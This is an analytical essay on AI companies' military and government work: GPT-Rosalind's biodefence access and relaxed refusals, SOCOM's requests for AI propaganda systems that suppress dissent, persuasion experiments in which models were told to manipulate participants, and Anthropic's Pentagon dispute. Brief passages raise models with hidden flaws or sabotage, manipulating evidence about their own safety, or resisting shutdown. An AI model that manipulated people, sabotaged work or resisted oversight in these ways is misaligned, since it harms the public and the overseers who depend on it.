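Biodefence scientists try to protect people from disease, including disease that an enemy spreads on purpose. To test a vaccine, they need the pathogen or a safe substitute. To find out whether the vaccine would still work against an altered strain, they have to predict the alteration or make it. Either way, they may learn which changes would defeat the vaccine, which a weapon-maker would also want to know.

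Modelling a threat on a computer is safer than making it, because nothing can infect the staff or escape the building. But someone can still copy the results, and another laboratory could try to make the threat.

Hacking involves a similar overlap, but an exploit stops working once a company has fixed the flaw and its customers have installed the fix. Biologists usually have no equivalent remedy. A treatment for a dangerous strain may take years to develop, and publishing details of the strain could help an attacker in the meantime. Knowledge from biodefence research can therefore stay dangerous for much longer than a zero-day.

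A simple rule about permission is also harder to write. OpenAI can tell a Daybreak customer to attack only systems it owns or may test. A biodefence laboratory does all its work in its own building, as a weapons laboratory would, so a rule about ownership would not distinguish between them. The developer has to consider what the work is for, but a scientist's first several questions may be the same in both cases.

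The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, an OpenAI partner and research centre that does much of its work for the US military, plans to use an OpenAI model to screen altered enzymes. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists the aims as treatments, countermeasures and "emerging biothreat characterization". Characterising a threat means working out what it is and what it can do. Defenders need that knowledge to prepare for a threat, but it would also help someone who wanted to use the threat.

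### Who can use GPT-Rosalind?

That project uses GPT-Rosalind, a model OpenAI built for research in biology and medicine. OpenAI opened it to selected US government bodies and allied partners on 29 May 2026, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026). On the same day, the company began sponsoring access for outside developers who build tools against pandemics and biological attacks.

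A government body qualifies if it has an approved mission in public health or biodefence. OpenAI lists early-warning systems, outbreak planning, diagnostics, and the development of treatments and vaccines as suitable work. Lawrence Livermore, one of the named partners, is studying how such tools could help scientists choose better candidates for medical countermeasures. The laboratory also uses AI for nuclear deterrence, which is a good reason to approve particular projects instead of whole institutions.

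OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published five days later, rates the new version High in biology and chemistry, below Critical. The company lifted two restrictions for approved users. It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and it did not use the automated monitors that, on its main products, block potentially unsafe answers in real time.

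The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, as well as the hacking requests it would ordinarily refuse. Customers must limit access to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI looks for signs of weapons work or use outside the approved purpose, and can withdraw access.

Government applicants have their own route, which supports work including "biological threat assessment." Private applicants also go through business verification and compliance screening, meant to keep out impostors and unsuitable buyers. The difference is reasonable because an agency's identity is easier to establish than a small company's.

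OpenAI's terms for GPT-Rosalind are stricter than those for Daybreak Red, whose customers may build working exploits. With GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI refuses to help with the weapon itself and has published no exception for governments. It describes biosecurity, like cyber defence, as a "critical defensive" area of its government work.

The remaining refusal depends on recognising malice, which will be difficult in biodefence. A scientist assessing a threat has a legitimate reason to ask how it might become worse, but the model may have no evidence of that reason beyond the scientist's word. OpenAI's later review could catch a project that drifts from its approved purpose, but the company acknowledges that the review depends on how a customer runs the model and what information reaches OpenAI.

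Approved users benefit mainly from the removal of refusals and blocking, though GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is also a somewhat better laboratory assistant than GPT-5.5, the more widely distributed model from which OpenAI developed it. One of OpenAI's tests used 52 laboratory procedures that scientists with doctorates had written from their own experience, with realistic mistakes added. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 correctly answered 53% of the questions about how to fix them, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on a test of virology problems, at 51% against 54%. OpenAI had not specifically trained it on virology or on creating biological threats.

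### What would a state gain that it doesn't already have?

Much of the public discussion of biological risk is about people with little training. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) introduces a year of work with OpenAI by imagining a graduate student who asks a chatbot about a complex experiment, and a malicious person who wants to create a disease. It warns that either case could end badly, whatever the person intended.

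State laboratories already employ experts, so how much they gain from AI depends on whether they lack a particular specialist. The hypothetical example below assumes a project with ten independent steps, all of which must succeed.

| Team | Effect of the model | Chance of success without it | Chance of success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Raises success at every step from 50% to 80% | 0.1% | 11% |
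| Complete expert team | Raises success at every step from 95% to 97% | 60% | 74% |
| Expert team missing one specialist | Raises the specialist's step from 10% to 90%; the other nine stay at 95% | 6% | 57% |

The novices' chance rises about a hundredfold, which is why developers worry about them, especially as novices far outnumber state programmes. But the expert team without its specialist gains the most in percentage points. A model that teaches only laboratory basics would leave that team's chance at 6%.

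OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework treats AI that lowers barriers or increases impact as dangerous for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as it does for hacking. AI would be more likely to increase a well-staffed state programme's impact than to lower the barriers it faces. For these weapons, the definition of danger also includes accidents, which can happen in a laboratory with no hostile aims.

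There is some evidence that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could not replace a scarce specialist in protein or DNA design. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to pick out the one protein in a group of five that attached to its target. It reached 3% even with four attempts, while OpenAI had proposed 50% as the level that would be worrying. In another test, the DNA sequences it designed beat those from a simple, freely available method 14% of the time, far below the 80% that OpenAI had set as a sign of significant ability.

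These results suggest that a state programme was unlikely to gain much design skill from this model alone in June 2026. They are weaker evidence about a team that combined the model with its own data and specialised software. The tests also cover only two narrow tasks, and a team could lack a specialist for a different one.

The United States already has the specialists, materials and test records for nuclear weapons work, so a model at Los Alamos mostly helps the laboratory work faster. Gary Grider, its director of high-performance computing, told Vox that people had come to depend on the tool surprisingly fast. The same model might save more work for a country without nuclear weapons, which would have more to learn, but no model can supply the plutonium or enriched uranium. Access to those materials limits a new nuclear programme, and hacking has no close equivalent to that limit.

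### Has an agency asked for help with a banned weapon?

None of these agreements, company documents or news reports describes a security agency asking a developer to help build a chemical or biological weapon. The research at Los Alamos concerns a nuclear arsenal that the United States openly maintains. GPT-Rosalind's known purposes are protective, and the overlap between biodefence and weapons research is not evidence that anyone is using biodefence to hide weapons work.

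The Pentagon has sought fewer refusals in general. Biddle (2026) obtained documents, reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, that include contract text calling for an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the text was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the text came from the final contract, then retracted that, so it is unclear whether the final contract included the wording.

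The quoted phrase doesn't mention any specific weapon, and armed forces have ordinary reasons to want it. For example, a model trained for the public might refuse to discuss explosives with an officer planning a lawful operation. But the phrase also doesn't exclude biological weapons, where OpenAI keeps a refusal in place even for vetted scientists. A contract could allow what the officer needs and still state that this refusal remains.

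## What happens when the military wants persuasion tools?

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the American military's special forces, wants AI that can spread propaganda abroad and respond to people who contradict it. AI developers' safety frameworks differ more on this ability than on help with biological weapons. Google DeepMind has a provisional threshold for it, OpenAI removed its threshold in 2025, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has none. A developer's safety framework may therefore not cover a military request for persuasion tools.

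### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a Critical level for persuasion, as it did for hacking. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definition in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A model reached this level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest, which no advertiser or government has ever managed to do.

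OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, when it adopted five criteria for the risks it tracks. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what older tools allowed, and the harm has to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet the criteria but didn't say which ones it failed. It could fail several, because opinions usually change slowly, people can change their minds back, and governments ran propaganda campaigns long before language models existed. AI might make those campaigns much larger or cheaper, though.

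OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, alongside the usage rules and misuse investigations that would cover persuasion instead. Unlike safeguards tied to a threshold, these measures do not become stricter as models become more persuasive. In 2025, the Model Spec banned using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views. OpenAI has since revised it, but the ban probably survived, because Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

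OpenAI brought manipulation back into its published risk policies in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. It defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The definition doesn't exempt governments. But OpenAI set levels only for the other three risks in the document, and it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. It argues that monitoring a model after release protects against influence operations better than testing it beforehand.

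### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the European code

Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold in September 2025 and kept it in the current edition of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026. The company labels the threshold exploratory and applies it only where severe harm could reasonably result. It recommends the same security for the model weights as for hacking and weapons, and argues against stricter security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

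The definition covers changes in belief and behaviour that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". A chatbot that argues with someone for half an hour fits this definition, and automated accounts that reply to people probably would too. A false news article that an officer generates with the model and publishes on a website fits less well, because its readers never interact with the model.

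In a footnote to the May 2025 edition of its policy, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. The July 2026 edition still has no persuasion threshold. Anthropic mentions manipulation there only as something that a model with bad goals might do to its users or to the evidence about its safety. The company's legal compliance document, published in December 2025, does cover harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic (2026), and has a tiered system for judging models against the risks it lists.

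The European Union's code of practice is one reason manipulation now appears in these legal documents. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the code's safety chapter describes one way for makers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under EU law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for complying with the code, includes an August draft and a November one. Both were written for a hypothetical developer, so they aren't evidence of any company's position. METR's definition of manipulation, based on the code, covers attempts to sway either large populations or powerful decision-makers.

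The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a version of a model built only for SOCOM would probably fall outside the European rules that brought manipulation back into these documents.

| Document | Date | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, first version | Replaced April 2025 | Tracked, with a Critical level |
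| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, second version | April 2025 | Left to other policies |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | May 2025 | Footnote: not understood well enough to include |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Included as a risk |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 2026 | One exploratory threshold |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Included as a risk, with no levels |
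| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | July 2026 | No threshold |

### What Special Operations Command has asked for

The American armed forces call their propaganda military information support operations, or MISO. The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, describes MISO as informing and influencing chosen audiences to make an enemy less aggressive, and says it may also reduce military and civilian casualties. Leaflets urging soldiers to surrender are an old example.

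SOCOM has wanted AI for this work since at least 2020, when its commander, General Richard Clarke, said information operations would need machine-learning tools. In October 2022 it added a section on MISO to a list of technologies it was seeking. SOCOM wanted a new generation of deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) to "generate messages and influence operations via non-traditional channels", according to TheBlaze, which follows an earlier report by The Intercept.

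SOCOM later sought much more. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (25 August 2025) quotes from a list of what SOCOM hoped to buy within five to seven years. It wanted "agentic AI or multi-LLM agent systems", in which several language models take different roles and work with little supervision, to "increase the scale of influence operations". The system would collect posts from the internet, analyse them and reply with messages that served SOCOM's aims. SOCOM also wanted it to be able to "suppress dissenting arguments" and to "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

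SOCOM also wanted the system to have access to the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people who were trying to discredit SOCOM's messages, and to use what it found there to write a more targeted message for each of them. If a foreign journalist posted evidence that a popular news page was an American front, the system would find the post, study the journalist's contacts and earlier writing, and write replies meant to sway the journalist. If access to "systems" meant breaking into the journalist's accounts, the request would also fall under a developer's rules on hacking.

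Planners would rehearse a campaign on simulated individuals and on "comprehensive models of entire societies" before it began. If this worked, it might be the most useful part of the request for SOCOM, because planners could discard hundreds of weak messages before anyone saw them. The simulations might also mislead planners. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that planners who rely on AI to understand an unfamiliar country will probably hear what they already want to hear.

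The list shows what SOCOM wanted but not what it has bought, and the published extracts don't name a developer. SOCOM's spokesman, Dan Lessard, confirmed that the command was pursuing AI tools. He said that its online operations do not target the American public and that Pentagon rules require human oversight and decision-making. Such oversight is hard to reconcile with SOCOM's own reason for wanting the system, which is that the internet moves too fast for military staff to keep up. People could approve a campaign's aims and audience, but they could hardly read every reply before it was posted.

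SOCOM's supporters point to China and Russia. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, told The Intercept that both countries already run large influence efforts with AI and that countering them probably requires AI on a similar scale. The leading example is GoLaxy, a Chinese system that reportedly tailors propaganda to its audience and has taken part in campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus* goes beyond defence and argues that AI agents would be useful at every stage of an offensive campaign abroad, from choosing sources to timing posts. It also argues that the United States need not "play fair" with foreign targets who show no restraint themselves.

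American commanders also worry about being targeted with these tools. Defense One (2026) reported that in August 2026 Frank Bradley, a US special operations leader, told an industry meeting that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. Bradley's staff had played deepfake pranks that outsiders probably could not have detected. If Bradley is right about this loss of trust, an American deepfake campaign would add to the problem even if it were meant as a response.

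### The campaign against a Chinese vaccine

The Pentagon has run at least one covert campaign that could have led to civilian deaths. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the Pentagon had used fake social media accounts during the COVID-19 pandemic to undermine confidence in China's Sinovac vaccine. The accounts called the vaccine "fake", although the World Health Organization had judged it safe and effective. According to The Intercept's summary of the Reuters investigation, the Pentagon feared that the vaccine would draw Asian countries closer to China. General Jonathan Braga, who then led special operations in the Pacific, had pressed superiors in Washington to fight back in the "information space".

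The campaign didn't need a language model. It matters to safety frameworks because it shows a plausible route from persuasion to mass harm, and because a lawful military under civilian control ran it. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of people killed or gravely injured. Suppose a campaign in a country with 60 million adults persuades one in every hundred, or 600,000 people, to refuse a vaccine. If the vaccine would have saved one in every 200 of them, the campaign has killed 3,000 people. This is not an estimate of the real campaign's effects, since nobody has established how many people it influenced, but a very small average change in belief could be enough to meet OpenAI's threshold.

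### How persuasive are the models?

Google DeepMind has run some of the largest published experiments on deliberate manipulation by AI. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers measured each participant's beliefs, then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One group saw material without AI, the second talked to a model that had a goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the third talked to a model explicitly told to manipulate them. Afterwards the researchers measured beliefs again, gave participants a choice, and explained the deception.

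The topics included simulated investments and dietary supplements. The models were least effective at harmful manipulation on health. Success on one topic did not predict success on another, so a developer can't test a model on investments and assume that the result holds for elections or vaccines. The models used the most manipulative tactics when the researchers told them to. King doesn't give a single figure for how far beliefs or choices moved, which is reasonable because the results varied so much by topic.

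These experiments are a good test of what a model can do in a private conversation with a stranger, but much weaker evidence about a covert campaign. Participants had agreed to take part and gave the model their attention, while a propagandist has to get noticed among thousands of other posts. A real campaign could also be more persuasive than the experiments suggest, because it could reach the same person for months through accounts that seem to belong to neighbours. King leaves audio, video and AI agents for later research, and those are the tools on SOCOM's lists.

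The studies may also be too small to detect the effects that matter most. If all nine were the same size and split evenly, each group had about 370 people. Comparing two groups of that size on a yes-or-no choice would reliably detect a change of about ten percentage points. Detecting a one-point change, like the one in the vaccine example, would require nearly 40,000 people in each group. More sensitive measures, such as belief scales completed before and after, would lower that number, but small effects would still be hard to detect. OpenAI wants a tracked risk to be both measurable and severe, but persuasion can do severe harm through effects that are very hard to measure.

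Another experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024 and cited by The Intercept, found that language models could write text nearly as persuasive to Americans as propaganda from real covert campaigns by foreign states. On that evidence, the main gain for a military is lower cost, because a machine that writes about as well as a paid propagandist can write for many more audiences at once.

So far, cheaper propaganda has not clearly led to successful campaigns. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that Iranian, Chinese and Russian groups had used its tools for covert influence, but that none had been particularly successful. Brooking thinks AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective", and notes that an American network of fake accounts exposed in 2022, which did not use AI, had attracted little interest. These are fair reasons to doubt SOCOM's hopes, but the evidence comes from older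 models and detected campaigns, so it would miss any that worked and stayed secret.

### What a request would run into

If a model has reached Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, the company must assess the remaining risk of an external release and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case. A request to a developer without such a threshold doesn't trigger these steps. Staff compare the request with the usage policy and the customer's contract, and they don't need to know how persuasive the model is.

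OpenAI's ordinary rules seem to forbid much of what SOCOM described, since a system that suppresses dissent manipulates political views. OpenAI investigates foreign groups that use its models for such manipulation. But none of the bans it announced for its Pentagon agreement clearly covers propaganda for a foreign public. The company would have to decide whether its general rule on manipulation still applied to a military customer.

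ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Psychological Manipulation and Deceptive Content* records that Anthropic forbids influence operations and large-scale disinformation. Anthropic can, however, adapt its restrictions in contracts with government agencies. The exception it announced for intelligence analysis let agencies use Claude to identify covert influence campaigns, but an agency that wanted to run one would need new contract terms.

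Google's threshold wouldn't settle the matter either, because the company defines misuse by what "threat actors" might do and doesn't say whether an allied military could be one. Google also lets its staff treat a small, private deployment as less risky than a public one. That makes sense for a biology model that only a few scientists can use, but little sense for a persuasion model, because SOCOM could be the only customer and still put the model's messages in front of millions of people.

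A developer's refusal might also change little, because the armed forces can run an open-weight model themselves and propaganda doesn't need the best model available. Refusal would matter more for the harder parts of SOCOM's list, such as agents that can run a campaign for weeks or simulate a society, where a frontier model would probably do better.

### Should persuasion have a threshold?

The best argument for leaving persuasion out of safety frameworks is that nobody knows where to set the threshold. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) considered persuasion hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a biological weapon, and thought OpenAI's terms of service were a reasonable place to deal with it. The same skill can sell a false cure or convince a frightened patient to take a real one. A threshold set too low would hold back useful models,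 and one set as high as OpenAI's old Critical level might never apply.

Mowshowitz agrees that many of the problems need a society-wide response but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from preparing for them. Another critic told Fortune that downgrading the risk was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Developers have acted under similar uncertainty before. Google DeepMind published a threshold while admitting that the research was at an early stage, and told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that it had developed new tests with human participants.

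OpenAI's preference for monitoring over testing is sensible for its public products. Investigators can see thousands of accounts posting similar messages, which no test before release would reveal. But this approach depends on OpenAI seeing what its customers do, and the company accepts that it may see little in highly sensitive government settings. If SOCOM ran a model on a classified network, OpenAI would have no threshold to apply and could do little monitoring.

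Another danger is that a government will turn the tool on its own citizens. A propaganda system needs only a new audience and some new data to be redirected, whereas a hacking tool made for a foreign ministry's computers may not work on anyone else's. American law and Pentagon policy generally forbid the military to aim propaganda at Americans, and *Channeling Augustus*, which favours such operations abroad, firmly opposes American use of these tools at home. Even an honest commander can't fully comply, because a Spanish-language post written for Venezuela will also reach readers in Florida. Other governments that buy the same ability may have no such law.

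Domestic use also weakens Google DeepMind's argument that society can defend itself. Those defences include journalists who expose false stories, opponents who answer them and voters who remove officials for lying. SOCOM asked for a system that could identify people who challenged its messages and try to influence them individually. A government that used such a system at home would be targeting the people who provide those defences.

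Developers could restrict the worst uses without first agreeing on how to measure persuasion. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told The Intercept that the scope of a campaign matters most. He would not be very worried if foreign soldiers wrongly believed that a raid was coming by helicopter on Wednesday instead of by boat on Tuesday. A contract with SOCOM could allow that kind of battlefield deception but forbid using the model for campaigns aimed at civilians, such as telling a country's population that a working vaccine is fake.

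## What have developers refused, and did safety frameworks play a part?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and it has since lost most of its classified work for the Pentagon. No threshold in its safety framework covered either use. Anthropic's rules for the military allowed offensive cyber operations, although it considers hacking ability dangerous enough to keep its best hacking model from the public.

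### What Anthropic would not allow

The fullest account of the dispute is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The companies supplying Claude to the military accepted a special usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026, that policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, which supports Axios' earlier report of plans for such cyber work. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

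Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the military used the model. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the scoring tool couldn't block anything. If an office had used Claude to track a million Americans, the company would have found out only if somebody told it.

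In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, for three months. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run a weapon.

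Phone-location data illustrates the worry about surveillance. An agency can buy these records from a data broker, but its analysts could never read billions of them. A model could work out from the same records where each person sleeps, worships and protests.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's term. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic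 a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Unlike Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a president is elected and can be voted out. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

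There was also a practical objection. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander facing an incoming attack could hardly wait for an answer. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also imprecise, so much could depend on how the vendor later interpreted them. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave weight to a recent dispute over whether the bans covered an overseas operation already under way. The evidence for that dispute is thin. Michael cited a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software supplier, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

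Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor becoming essential to military missions while reserving control over lawful uses.

Michael also argued that Anthropic was itself a danger, because it might disable Claude in the middle of an operation or build hidden flaws into a later version. The claim about disabling Claude failed in the California case, where Judge Lin found that a deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

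Hidden flaws in a future model are harder to rule out. At a hearing in May, one appeals judge called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. This risk applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than the others, which left distrust of Anthropic as its remaining argument.

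The argument about democratic control is better than the one about sabotage, but it has a gap, because "all lawful uses" includes any use that Congress hasn't yet considered. If Amodei is right that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, a vendor that declines to help isn't overruling elected lawmakers, because they haven't made a decision. Refusing to sell also isn't a veto when the Pentagon can buy from someone else. An early analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, accepted that Claude raised real concerns about the vendor's reliability but concluded that the designation exceeded what the law authorised.

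### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which led to separate cases in California and Washington. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had applied a statute about sabotage by an "adversary" to a company that didn't fit the definition. It also counted against the government that Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply the military days before calling it a threat, and that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say the two sides were "very close". Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

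On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that manipulation does not require a bad motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could make ordinary licence terms count as security risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different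 threat.

The courts also disagreed about the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, whose majority opinion is excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without any penalty. Amodei had published a long essay on the subject in January while the talks continued. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic turned down the contract term. That timeline is good evidence of what set off the exclusion, but it doesn't explain why the February orders also covered agencies with no military role and contractors' private business, which was part of Lin's case.

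Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Its supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

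The appeals ruling could affect safety frameworks even though none caused the dispute. The D.C. Circuit's evidence against Anthropic included restrictions built into Claude that had stopped government users' tasks. The court's examples of built-in limits include Claude's refusal to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, a safeguard of the kind Anthropic's framework calls for. If motive doesn't matter, the Pentagon could in principle call a biology filter a supply-chain risk. It hasn't tried, and the court also relied on the contract dispute, so a filter alone might not be enough to justify that label.

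### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the day the government broke with Anthropic. Two of its three bans, on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, cover the same subjects as Anthropic's, so it is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted them. In a 9 January memorandum, Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Either OpenAI got an exception or its bans forbid little that the law would otherwise allow. Amodei took the second view and called the arrangement "safety theater" in a message to staff, but he runs a rival company and had just lost the government as a customer.

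OpenAI's view of who should decide is closer to the government's. It wants the democratic process to settle the most important questions about military AI, with companies informing those decisions but not making them alone. It also supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Congress banned those uses, a contract for "any lawful use" would exclude them, so vendors would not have to refuse them.

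Google once had a broader ban than either company. In 2018, after its employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Around the same time, it urged the government to reform procurement so that the military and intelligence agencies could adopt AI faster. The pledge was a statement of company principles, made years before any developer had a safety framework, and Google could withdraw it without renegotiating a contract or reassessing a model.

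All four companies had Pentagon contracts by then or soon afterwards. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) describes records that The Intercept sued to obtain and finds that each company has a close relationship with the military. Google has since signed a deal for classified use of its Gemini models, according to The Information. Under Hegseth's memorandum, any later contract with Google or xAI should include the term "any lawful use". Hegseth also told Amodei that the Pentagon's other vendors had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. Google and xAI therefore probably accepted the term that Anthropic refused, though the memorandum is weaker evidence than the contracts would be.

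### Did any refusal come from a framework?

A safety framework probably played a part in one case of refusal in the court record. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency. Given the agency's work, Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are a likely cause. Anthropic treated the refusals as a problem to fix and worked with the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission.

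| Refusal or limit | Where the company set it | Does it match a framework threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans | Usage policy for military customers | No |
| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare | Usage policy for military customers | No |
| Claude's refusals at the CDC | Safeguards in the commercial model | Probably, for biological weapons; Anthropic resolved the problem |
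| OpenAI: three bans in the Pentagon agreement | Contract | No |
| OpenAI: no promise of "minimal refusal rates", by its own account | Contract negotiations | No, though the promise could have weakened framework safeguards |
| OpenAI: no help with making biological weapons, even for vetted biodefence staff | Refusals trained into the model | Yes |
| Google: no AI for weapons, until 2025 | Company principles | No |

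Safety frameworks support some limits on government customers, but the limits that customers have publicly disputed came from usage policies and contracts. Anthropic's rewritten framework took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei. Neither the old version nor the new one had a threshold for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

By contrast, developers have supplied hacking capabilities even though they call them dangerous. Michael, who had fought Anthropic's restrictions, agreed about the danger. In June, he said he was worried about "cyber weapons" such as Mythos and that companies had a responsibility to be careful with them, according to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*.

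The contrast is real but less damning than it first looks. Anthropic was already allowing military hacking in January 2026, when its models were far worse at building exploits than the later Mythos and its framework listed hacking only as an ability under assessment. The NSA's reported use of Mythos for offensive work suggests that Anthropic did not withdraw that permission when Mythos arrived. Keeping the permission still wouldn't breach the framework, which had no cyber threshold by then.

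### Why allow hacking and refuse the other two?

Legality poorly explains what Anthropic refused and what it allowed. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so a ban on unlawful ones would not have blocked any of its requests. Anthropic refused uses that the law might permit, but allowed hacking, which usually breaks the law of the target's country.

The target's nationality explains Anthropic's surveillance ban well. Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and allowed intelligence work abroad, and its NSA contract reportedly makes a similar distinction. But nationality can't explain the ban on autonomous weapons, because that ban would mostly protect foreigners.

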